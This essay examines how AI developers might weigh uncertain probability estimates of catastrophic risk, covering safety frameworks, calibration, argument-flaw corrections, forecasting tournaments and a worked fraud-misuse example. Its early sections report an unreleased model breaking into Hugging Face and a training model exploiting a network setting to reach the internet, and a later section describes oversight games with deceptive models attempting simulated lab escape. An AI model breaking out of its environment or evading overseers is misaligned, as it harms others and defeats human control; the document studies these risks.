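# How AI developers should use probability estimates of catastrophic risk in their decisions

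## The decisions developers face and the estimates they have

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. These models write software, work on a computer for long stretches with little supervision and answer expert questions in biology and chemistry. The same abilities could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and a model might also do serious damage through its own actions, without anyone intending it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or the destabilization of systems on which whole societies depend. Companies and laws set different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, cites the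 British government's National Risk Register, which sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage.

Developers can't calculate the rate of AI catastrophes from past records, as insurers can for house fires, because no such records exist. Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore making a judgement. Developers still have to make several decisions about each new model.

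### Six decisions

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, in which staff train and test it in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which other people and organizations get access to it. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. A developer faces six decisions across these stages. The table refers to a model's weights, which are the many numbers, set during training, that determine how it operates.

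| Decision | What the company chooses | Can it undo the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training | Whether to make a model more capable | Yes, by stopping and locking the model away, unless the model has already acted on outside systems or someone has stolen the weights |
| Use the model internally | Whether employees may give it real work and access to company systems | It can end the access, but not always repair what the model did with it |
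| Release the model | Whether outsiders may use it, and in what form | Yes, while the model runs only on computers the company controls; no, once the company has published the weights |
| Restrict access | Which users get which abilities | Yes, in either direction |
| Withdraw the model | Whether to take a released model out of service | Yes, by restoring it |
| Pause | Whether to stop training, testing or use for a time | Yes, though the lost time does not come back |

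Training carries risk even though no customer has the model yet, as two incidents in 2026 suggest. In July, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, still in training, exploited a faulty network setting and got limited access to the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese news site IT之家. Eight days later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward. On this view, continuing a run is a separate decision that a company has to make again as the model changes.

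Outsiders know least about how developers decide on internal releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that developers have become more open about external releases, but the factors behind internal ones remain unclear. It adds that some researchers suspect many companies have no real procedure for internal releases. This matters because companies often give their most advanced systems to their own staff first. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can connect an internally deployed model to the internet and to the company's message channels, code and infrastructure.

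A developer can release a model while keeping it on its own servers, whether it admits users gradually, vets them, or lets anyone send requests. In all these cases it can cut off access later. If it publishes the weights, other people will have working copies that it can't delete. Even a release that the developer can reverse may have effects that it can't, because withdrawing a model doesn't remove instructions that users have already copied from it.

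Pausing has become a routine decision. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports the chief executive's statement that no incident had prompted the delay.

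### The four parts of a risk estimate

A risk estimate is the probability, or range of probabilities, that a given harm occurs within a given time under given conditions. For example, a company's assessors might estimate a 1% chance that, within a year of release, someone uses its new model in an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, provided that the model runs only on the company's servers and a filter blocks requests for dangerous help.

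Suppose the company asks about attacks that kill more than 100 people. Every attack that kills more than 1,000 also kills more than 100, so the probability cannot go down, and the assessors now say 3%. The estimate rose because the question covers more attacks, not because the model became more dangerous.

The period works in the same way, and here there is a formula. If the chance is *p* in each year and the years are independent of one another, the chance of at least one such attack in *n* years is

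1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the annual probability *p* is 1%, the probability over three years is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%, and the probability over a single month (*n* = 1/12) is about 0.08%. Both figures are correct, so a manager who wants to reassure the board will quote the monthly figure, while a worried employee will quote the three-year one. The calculation also assumes that the risk is equal and independent from year to year, which is doubtful because attackers learn how to get round a filter and defenders learn how to stop attacks.

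Changing the conditions changes the estimate most directly. The assessors put the probability at 4% with the filter switched off, and at 6% if thieves take the weights, because then neither the filter nor the company's control over accounts helps. Finally, the assessors may acknowledge how little they know by replacing the 1% with a range from 0.2% to 5%. The harm, period and conditions haven't changed, but the company now has to decide what to do with a range whose top is 25 times its bottom.

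Figures in public debate often lack some of these parts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 25% in September 2025, according to Protos in *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. As Protos reports it, the figure has no period and no conditions. It may be a sincere summary of how worried he is, but nobody could use it to choose between releasing a model this month and holding it until spring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei himself rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on which safeguards developers build, how carefully they train, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. In terms of the four parts, the company's own choices belong among the conditions. A decision-maker therefore needs at least two estimates, one for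 each course of action open to the company, and the difference between them is often more useful than either estimate alone.

### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

Most leading developers have written down in advance how they will handle such choices. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess severe risks and what it will do at given levels of capability or risk. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest ones in late 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, a research organization that tests AI models and helped originate the idea, found that twelve companies had frameworks in force by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve had set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

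The trigger in these policies is a threshold. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) compares the three main kinds.

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation used in training. Training computation is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But engineers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses some dangerous small models and includes large harmless ones. The Forum recommends compute only as a first filter. Some laws still rely on compute thresholds, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with legal duties in mind, depends on those legal thresholds. OpenAI's older and better-known policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not.

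A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards or review. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as filtering requests or protecting the model's weights from theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its upcoming model Astra after concluding that it might have reached Critical for cyberattacks.

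A risk threshold limits the risk estimate itself by setting a level of harm and probability above which the risk is unacceptable. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Aviation regulators can set such limits because they have data from past flights and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers have little comparable data and little understanding of how their systems fail.

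Turning off the invented company's filter raises the risk estimate from 1% to 4%. It doesn't change how much computation the model took to train or the model's underlying ability to help an attacker, so the capability level stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and tend to leave out circumstances such as who is trying to cause it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability is an indirect measure but defends it as a workable compromise, easier to link to danger than compute and easier to measure than risk. The compromise seems sound for deciding when to examine a model more closely. It helps less with deciding whether to go ahead, because that depends on how much danger is left after the company has done what it can to reduce it.

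Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards, while inherent risk is the risk before them. For the invented company, the residual risk is 1% and the inherent risk is 4%. Frameworks typically assess residual risk in a second step, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. Evaluators first test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the company applies safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the planned release. The standards for that judgment are loosely worded. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms". A reader who knew the 1% estimate could not tell from any of these phrases whether the invented company may release its model, so someone has to decide. At OpenAI, an internal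 advisory group makes recommendations, which company leaders approve or reject.

### Words more often than numbers

Most companies decide by capability thresholds and verbal ratings, and published numerical probabilities of catastrophe are rare. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR reviewed contained capability thresholds. Microsoft rates models low, medium, high or critical, arguing that the science is young and that qualitative thresholds leave room for judgement. Two developers, xAI and Magic, rely much more on numbers, but these are benchmark scores, which measure how well a model does on a set of tasks. Getting from those scores to a probability that people die takes a long further argument. The Frontier Model Forum observes that when companies do put figures on the risk itself, the figures often come from experts rather than historical data.

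The law puts little pressure on companies to estimate risk numerically. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and lets them add risk estimates. Ziosi and colleagues point out that where the code does ask for estimates, companies can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a percentage.

The upheavals of 2026 have changed how developers train and monitor models much more than how they estimate catastrophic risk. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. The main new tool is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is under control. In September OpenAI still called full safety cases an aspiration, and doubted that it could make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants. Anthropic's *Risk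 Report* (2026), published in August, uses ratings such as "very unlikely" and "low" for its headline claims. Late in the year OpenAI's leaders proposed that all developers should show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds, as People Matters reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a numerical score for how well a model predicts text, which is useful but measures ability rather than danger.

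### The weight of an uncertain number

So the person who decides has, at best, a rating in words or a probability with a wide range around it. The reasons to proceed are much easier to state. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation a training run needs. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei says a few months often separate the leading American companies, while six to twelve months separate American from Chinese models. OpenAI has acknowledged that its September pause hurt it competitively. Some of these reasons are commercial and some are strategic, since a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may believe the world is safer if it stays ahead.

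Judgements about risk can also be wrong. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The decision not to monitor it followed from that error, and nobody had weighed the need for monitoring separately.

Developers must decide how much weight to give an uncertain risk estimate when they also have commercial and strategic reasons to proceed. If a company ignores the estimate because it is uncertain, the only figures left are the costs of delay, which favor release. If the company relies on the estimate alone, the decision can depend heavily on whether its assessors wrote 1% or 2%, and everyone who wants the release knows that the lower number helps their case.

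## When a probability of catastrophe can be trusted

Suppose one of the invented company's assessors puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and a colleague puts it at 2%. A manager choosing between them would normally ask who has the better record. That works for weather forecasters, who make thousands of forecasts and learn the next day whether each was right. A few small calculations show how badly it works for catastrophes.

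### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often things happen. For example, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance should occur. Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose two assessors predict whether a new model will pass each of ten tests, and it passes three. Assessor A gives every test a 30% chance, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which tests the model will pass. Assessor B gives five tests a 60% chance and the other five 0%, and all three passes are among the first five. B is also perfectly calibrated, but B's estimates are far more informative because they correctly rule out five of the tests.

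The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, picks up the difference. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. A misses by 0.7 on the three passes and by 0.3 on the seven failures, which gives (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09)/10 = 0.21. B misses by 0.4 on three tests and by 0.6 on two, and is exactly right on the rest, which gives (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36)/10 = 0.12.

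A common alternative, the logarithmic score, penalizes false certainty much more heavily. It depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so B's penalty would have been infinite if the model had passed any of the tests that B gave it a 0% chance of passing.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose that developers make 100 releases, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and none does. The probability of this result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if the true chance is 1% per release, and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, if it is 0.1%. The result is therefore only about two and a half times as likely under the lower figure. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should end up about 71% confident in the lower one. It would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to make a true chance of 0.1% hard to believe,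 because only then would the probability of such a record fall below 5%. Real releases are also neither identical nor independent, since each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

The Brier score is little help in choosing between low estimates of catastrophic risk. Over 100 releases without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 1% each time scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though the first forecaster's estimate was ten times higher.

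In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect from scores that a forecaster overestimates rare events. Forecasters F and G predict two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, and F reports it. G does too, except that she gives 1% to any event less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. For F to have a 95% chance of the better score, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score. The numbers are this large because G's rule affects only one event in a hundred and barely changes her expected score on those, while luck in which events happen moves both scores much more.

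These numbers are so large mostly because of the set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. If every question also concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly 800 questions would give F the same 95% chance. So anyone who can collect several hundred rare-event questions that resolve soon can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. A developer could collect that many about small incidents, such as a filter letting through a forbidden request, but nobody can for attacks that kill more than 1,000 people.

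### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A company might answer that its estimate doesn't depend on anyone's record, because its assessors derived it from an argument about how the harm would come about. But arguments fail too, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for that. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a million has really given P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that matters to a decision-maker is

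P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Take the claimed one in a million, and suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is eleven times the claimed figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the assessors now refine their argument until it yields one in a billion, the total only falls to about 1 in 100,000. If they leave the claim alone and halve the chance of a flaw, the total drops to about 6 in a million. Below a certain level, then, checking the argument is worth more than improving its answer.

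The correction matters much less for larger estimates, so the formula is mainly useful for checking very small, reassuring ones. If the invented company's 1% estimate has a one-in-ten chance of resting on a flawed argument, and the risk is 5% if it does, the total risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%.

Error rates that Ord and colleagues collected from other fields suggest that 1 in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that a risk assessment has a serious flaw. None of them measures that chance directly. A statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and retraction catches only the most visible errors. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results had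 mistakes.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The model may leave something out. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. OpenAI's decision to run a model without monitoring had the second kind of flaw, because it was based on an underestimate of what the model could do. The model later broke into Hugging Face.

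Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that its collisions might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. A safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had around 30 steps, and if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far higher than the risk it reported. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. Their corrected bound was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still reach a correct conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* records that the physicist Michelangelo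 Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure can describe the risk if the physics is right, but it isn't credible as a statement of how sure anyone should be, all things considered.

If an estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk is probably higher, because there is almost no room for it to be lower. Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate could just as well mean the risk is lower. They also argue that a safety case can be good enough even though the chance of error never reaches zero, provided it adds independent arguments. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider gave three, all of which would have to fail for its conclusion to be wrong. The first is that black holes should evaporate. If they don't, the second is that they should be unable to shed their electric charge,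 and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that fails too, the third is that certain dense stars have survived, when any dangerous kind of black hole would have destroyed them long ago.

The weak point is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, so they start with an acceptable total risk and calculate how low P(X|not A) would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and 6.5 billion people are alive, the total probability of catastrophe must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the collider is acceptable only if the risk given a flaw is below 0.15%, and whoever wants to proceed has to justify believing that it is. A developer can use the same method, and needs only to state what its staff would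 have to believe for the release to be acceptable.

### Whether the atmosphere could burn

People who discuss AI risk often cite a calculation from the 1940s as the model of how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe properly. In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to sustain the reaction until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then did a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

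Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works. A fire in the air spreads only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it. The gas loses energy mainly through X-rays, which its electrons give off and which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists calculated both rates at a range of temperatures. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose but stayed above 1 throughout.

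Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists estimated this from the size of the nucleus, and where they were unsure they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. Wiescher and Langanke say that, without measurements, nobody in 1945 could rule out ignition. The 1946 report ended with the caveats that the air might burn in some less simple way and that more work was needed. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

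In the formula, P(X|A) was zero, because ignition could not happen if the argument was right. The remaining risk was the chance that the argument was flawed. Exaggerating the dangerous inputs protected the result against errors in those inputs, but not against a reaction that nobody had thought to include. Los Alamos made this kind of mistake in 1954 with a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected what one form of lithium would do in the explosion. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Igniting the atmosphere was always physically impossible, but a careful person had less reason to be certain of that in July 1945 than ten years later.

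The famous probability comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after a conversation with Compton, not from any of these calculations. According to her passage, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about "three in one million", and calculation then showed it to be slightly less. So in her account, three in a million was originally the limit he would accept. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. He also rejected the idea of a probability, writing in reply to a critic who had repeated Buck's figure that ignition was simply impossible.

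Later writers also copied the number incorrectly. Horgan gives it as one in three million, as does The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the story apocryphal and give 3 in 100,000. The highest of these versions is 90 times the lowest. People cite the case as a model of calculating before acting. The calculation compared two physical rates and found a margin between them, and somebody attached a probability to it afterwards.

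### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues define the Compton constant as the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. One of them, Max Tegmark, is the physicist who found the gap in the Brookhaven analysis. He told The Guardian that companies building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at everything, "have to calculate the percentage" and can't just say they feel good about it. His own estimate was 90%. He hoped that if several companies calculated the probability and agreed on it, governments would find the will to set common safety rules.

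Their paper proposes starting with games in which weaker AI systems try to stop stronger ones from getting past them, and measuring how often they succeed as the gap in ability grows. The researchers measure the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. At a gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight success rates range from 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory to 51.7% in a debate before a judge. They don't present these as estimates of the real danger, because the games are simple and the stronger models were prompted to be deceptive. More realistic versions might yield a probability worth using.

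Engels and colleagues also point out that one probability isn't enough if the test keeps recurring. If control could fail once every interval τ, with probability *p* each time, the chance of still having control at time *t* is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *t*/τ. The time until that chance falls to one half is

log(½) / log(1 − *p*) × τ.

If a company faces one test a year, and each test has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50% in about 69 years when *p* is 1% and in under seven when *p* is 10%. The company could therefore lower its long-run risk either by lowering *p* or by facing the test less often.

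The comparison with 1945 makes the proposal look stronger than it is. Konopinski and his colleagues could list the nuclear reactions that mattered and calculate an upper limit on the energy from each, but nobody can list the ways a system cleverer than its overseers might evade them. Any calculated Compton constant would therefore have a large chance of resting on a wrong argument, and under the formula that chance would outweigh a low result. Agreement between companies would help only if they used different methods. If they all ran the same games, one mistake about how games relate to real systems would undermine every estimate. The research is still useful even if nobody believes the final number, because it can show which kinds of oversight get worse as models improve.

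### What forecasters said when someone asked them

When nobody can calculate a probability, the alternative is to ask people to estimate it. The most careful attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar and the institute wrote up its results on AI. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a history of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The rest were experts on various risks, including around 30 on AI. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and the organizers gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

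Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted the other participants' forecasts, and scored well if those predictions were accurate. The table gives the median forecasts. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that AI reduces the population below 5,000.

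| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

For a developer, the 2030 rows are more relevant than the usually quoted figures for 2100, because a release decision made now mostly affects the next few years. The ratio between the two groups' figures is also highest for 2030, for both kinds of event. The superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2030 is one in a million, the same as in the worked example above. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their shared picture of AI is badly wrong, and a 1% risk of extinction if it is, their figure also rises elevenfold.

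Months of argument changed few participants' minds, even with money on offer for persuading others, according to the organizers' finding quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor. Different expectations about how soon AI would become very capable explain some of the disagreement between the groups, but not most of it. In a survey afterwards, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, which they defined roughly as cheap AI able to replace human labour entirely, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

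The superforecasters did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring, but this is weak evidence that their risk estimates are more accurate. Their advantage came from predicting one another, which may only show that they are a small circle who talk a lot. Within both groups, people with higher scores tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. Some of the participating teams also wrote that forecasts about advanced AI had a poor record, and that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

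The groups mostly agreed on how they would divide extra money or researchers among the large risks facing humanity, and both gave AI the largest share. If a decision would be the same at 0.38% and at 3%, it doesn't have to wait until someone finds out which estimate is right.

### The case against using such numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should set these forecasts aside. They argue that a state owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom. A government that wants to stop companies from publishing model weights, for instance, has to persuade those who would lose by the ban. A forecast can't justify a restriction unless someone can explain where the number came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can.

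The usual basis for trusting a probability is past experience of similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that human extinction through AI has none, because neither animal extinctions nor the industrial revolution is evidence about losing control of a superintelligent machine. They grant that this is a matter of degree, since no event exactly repeats another. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)*, written before their essay, had already relied on the same point, noting that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either. People who manage risks often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options and needs an estimate as much as the others do.

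Without experience of an event, a forecaster might rely on theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid large enough to end civilization, although nobody has seen one hit, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know from physics how frequency falls with size. AI has no comparable law connecting small failures to large ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is well supported on this point. The Compton constant is an attempt to fill this gap.

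That leaves judgement, which they describe as guesswork expressed in numbers. They point to the tournament, where an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed at least a hundredfold on extinction by 2100. Participants explained their forecasts with the kind of speculation anyone might offer, not with special knowledge or models. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so there is no way to tell which guesser to believe. The tournament's median forecasts, even the low ones, are still too high to treat the risk over this century as negligible, but only if the participants' guesses contain real information, which is the point in dispute.

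Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the guesses are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the upper end of her range, because its penalty for being too low can be infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the possibility of underestimates because they think those who want to restrict others carry the burden of proof. They think the errors matter because policymakers multiply the probability by billions of lives, so an estimate of 1% instead of 0.01% could seem to justify halting AI development.

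They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer measures that do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, the essay has no basis for claiming that restrictions would probably increase it, and that a sensible policy should also do good if the risk is high. This objection seems right. The essay gives strong reasons to distrust any particular estimate of extinction risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, and its case against restrictions depends on a judgement about their effects that is no better tested than the forecasts it criticizes.

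### One company and one model

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and say that forecasts may help companies, but they don't explain the exception. Part of the reason is that a company restricts mainly itself when it holds back its own model, so it doesn't have to justify the decision to the public as a state must. But when it releases a model, it exposes strangers to a risk they never agreed to. If the burden of proof falls on whoever imposes something on others, it falls here on those who want to release the model, and an unreliable estimate counts against them.

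The evidence also differs because the company's question covers one model, perhaps one year, and conditions it partly controls. Its staff can measure how often a filter fails or how much the model helps a novice, and they can often break the path to an attack into steps and estimate each. They still have to guess at other parts, especially how many people would try and whether someone will find a route nobody has imagined. The complaint about missing reference classes applies fully to these guesses but much less to the measured parts.

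Track records also become more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting milestones, such as performance on well-designed tests, because the outcomes are known quickly and the events aren't rare. A company can ask its assessors every month whether the next model will cross a capability threshold, or how many ways outside testers will find to get round the filter, and record their Brier scores. A bad score is a fair reason to listen to someone else, though a good one doesn't prove that an assessor can judge a one-in-a-thousand disaster. The estimates may also be biased in a different direction, since a company has a commercial interest in a low figure.

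A comparison of the risks of two courses of action is usually more trustworthy than either estimate alone. In the invented example, assessors put the risk at 1% with the filter on and 4% with it off. If they have overstated the number of would-be attackers tenfold, the true figures are about 0.1% and 0.4%, and the filter still removes three-quarters of the risk. The same error matters more when judging whether the risk is below a fixed limit, because it makes each estimate ten times too high. The comparison is less reliable if the assessors have missed a route to catastrophe that the filter doesn't block. If that route adds one percentage point to both figures, they become 2% and 5%, and the filter removes only three-fifths of the risk.

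## How an estimate of misuse risk is built

Misuse risk is the chance that people deliberately use a model to cause serious harm. It depends on how many people would try, how capable they are, what the model adds and what obstacles they face. Nobody can judge all of that at once, so assessors estimate each part separately and combine the results. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. Ziosi and colleagues describe how these engineers use event trees, which trace what could follow from a fault, and fault trees, which trace what could have caused an accident. Estimates of AI misuse mostly work forward, from an attacker's decision to try through to the harm.

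### A fraud, step by step

Suppose a company is about to release a model and worries that criminals will use it to trick large firms into making big payments. All numbers in this example are invented.

Assessors first choose a scenario, defined by a type of attacker, a type of target and a general method. "AI-assisted crime" would be too broad, because no single success rate could describe it. They then split the scenario into stages that must all succeed. In a payment fraud scenario, for example, a criminal has to deceive an employee, get the payment approved and move the money before the bank stops it.

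Next they estimate the baseline, which is what happens without the model. Records show 20 attempts a year, of which one succeeds. Then they estimate uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools available without it. They think better-written messages will deceive more employees, but they don't expect the model to help with the other two stages. They also expect easier fraud to attract more criminals.

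| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of deceiving the employee | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of getting the payment approved | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of moving the money in time | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Successful frauds a year | 1 | 2.4 |
| Annual loss, at $50 million each | $50 million | $120 million |

The model adds 1.4 successful frauds a year, or $70 million of harm. It would add $25 million if it only attracted more criminals, and $30 million if it only made each attempt more likely to succeed. The other $15 million comes from the two effects combined, since the extra attempts also succeed more often. A test of how much the model helps a single criminal would therefore capture less than half of the added harm.

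The assessors still have to subtract the effect of safeguards. Suppose a filter stops three-quarters of the criminals from getting useful help, and those it stops carry on as they would have without the model. The added harm falls from $70 million to $17.5 million. The reduction applies only to the added harm, not the full $120 million, because the filter does nothing about frauds that never involved the model.

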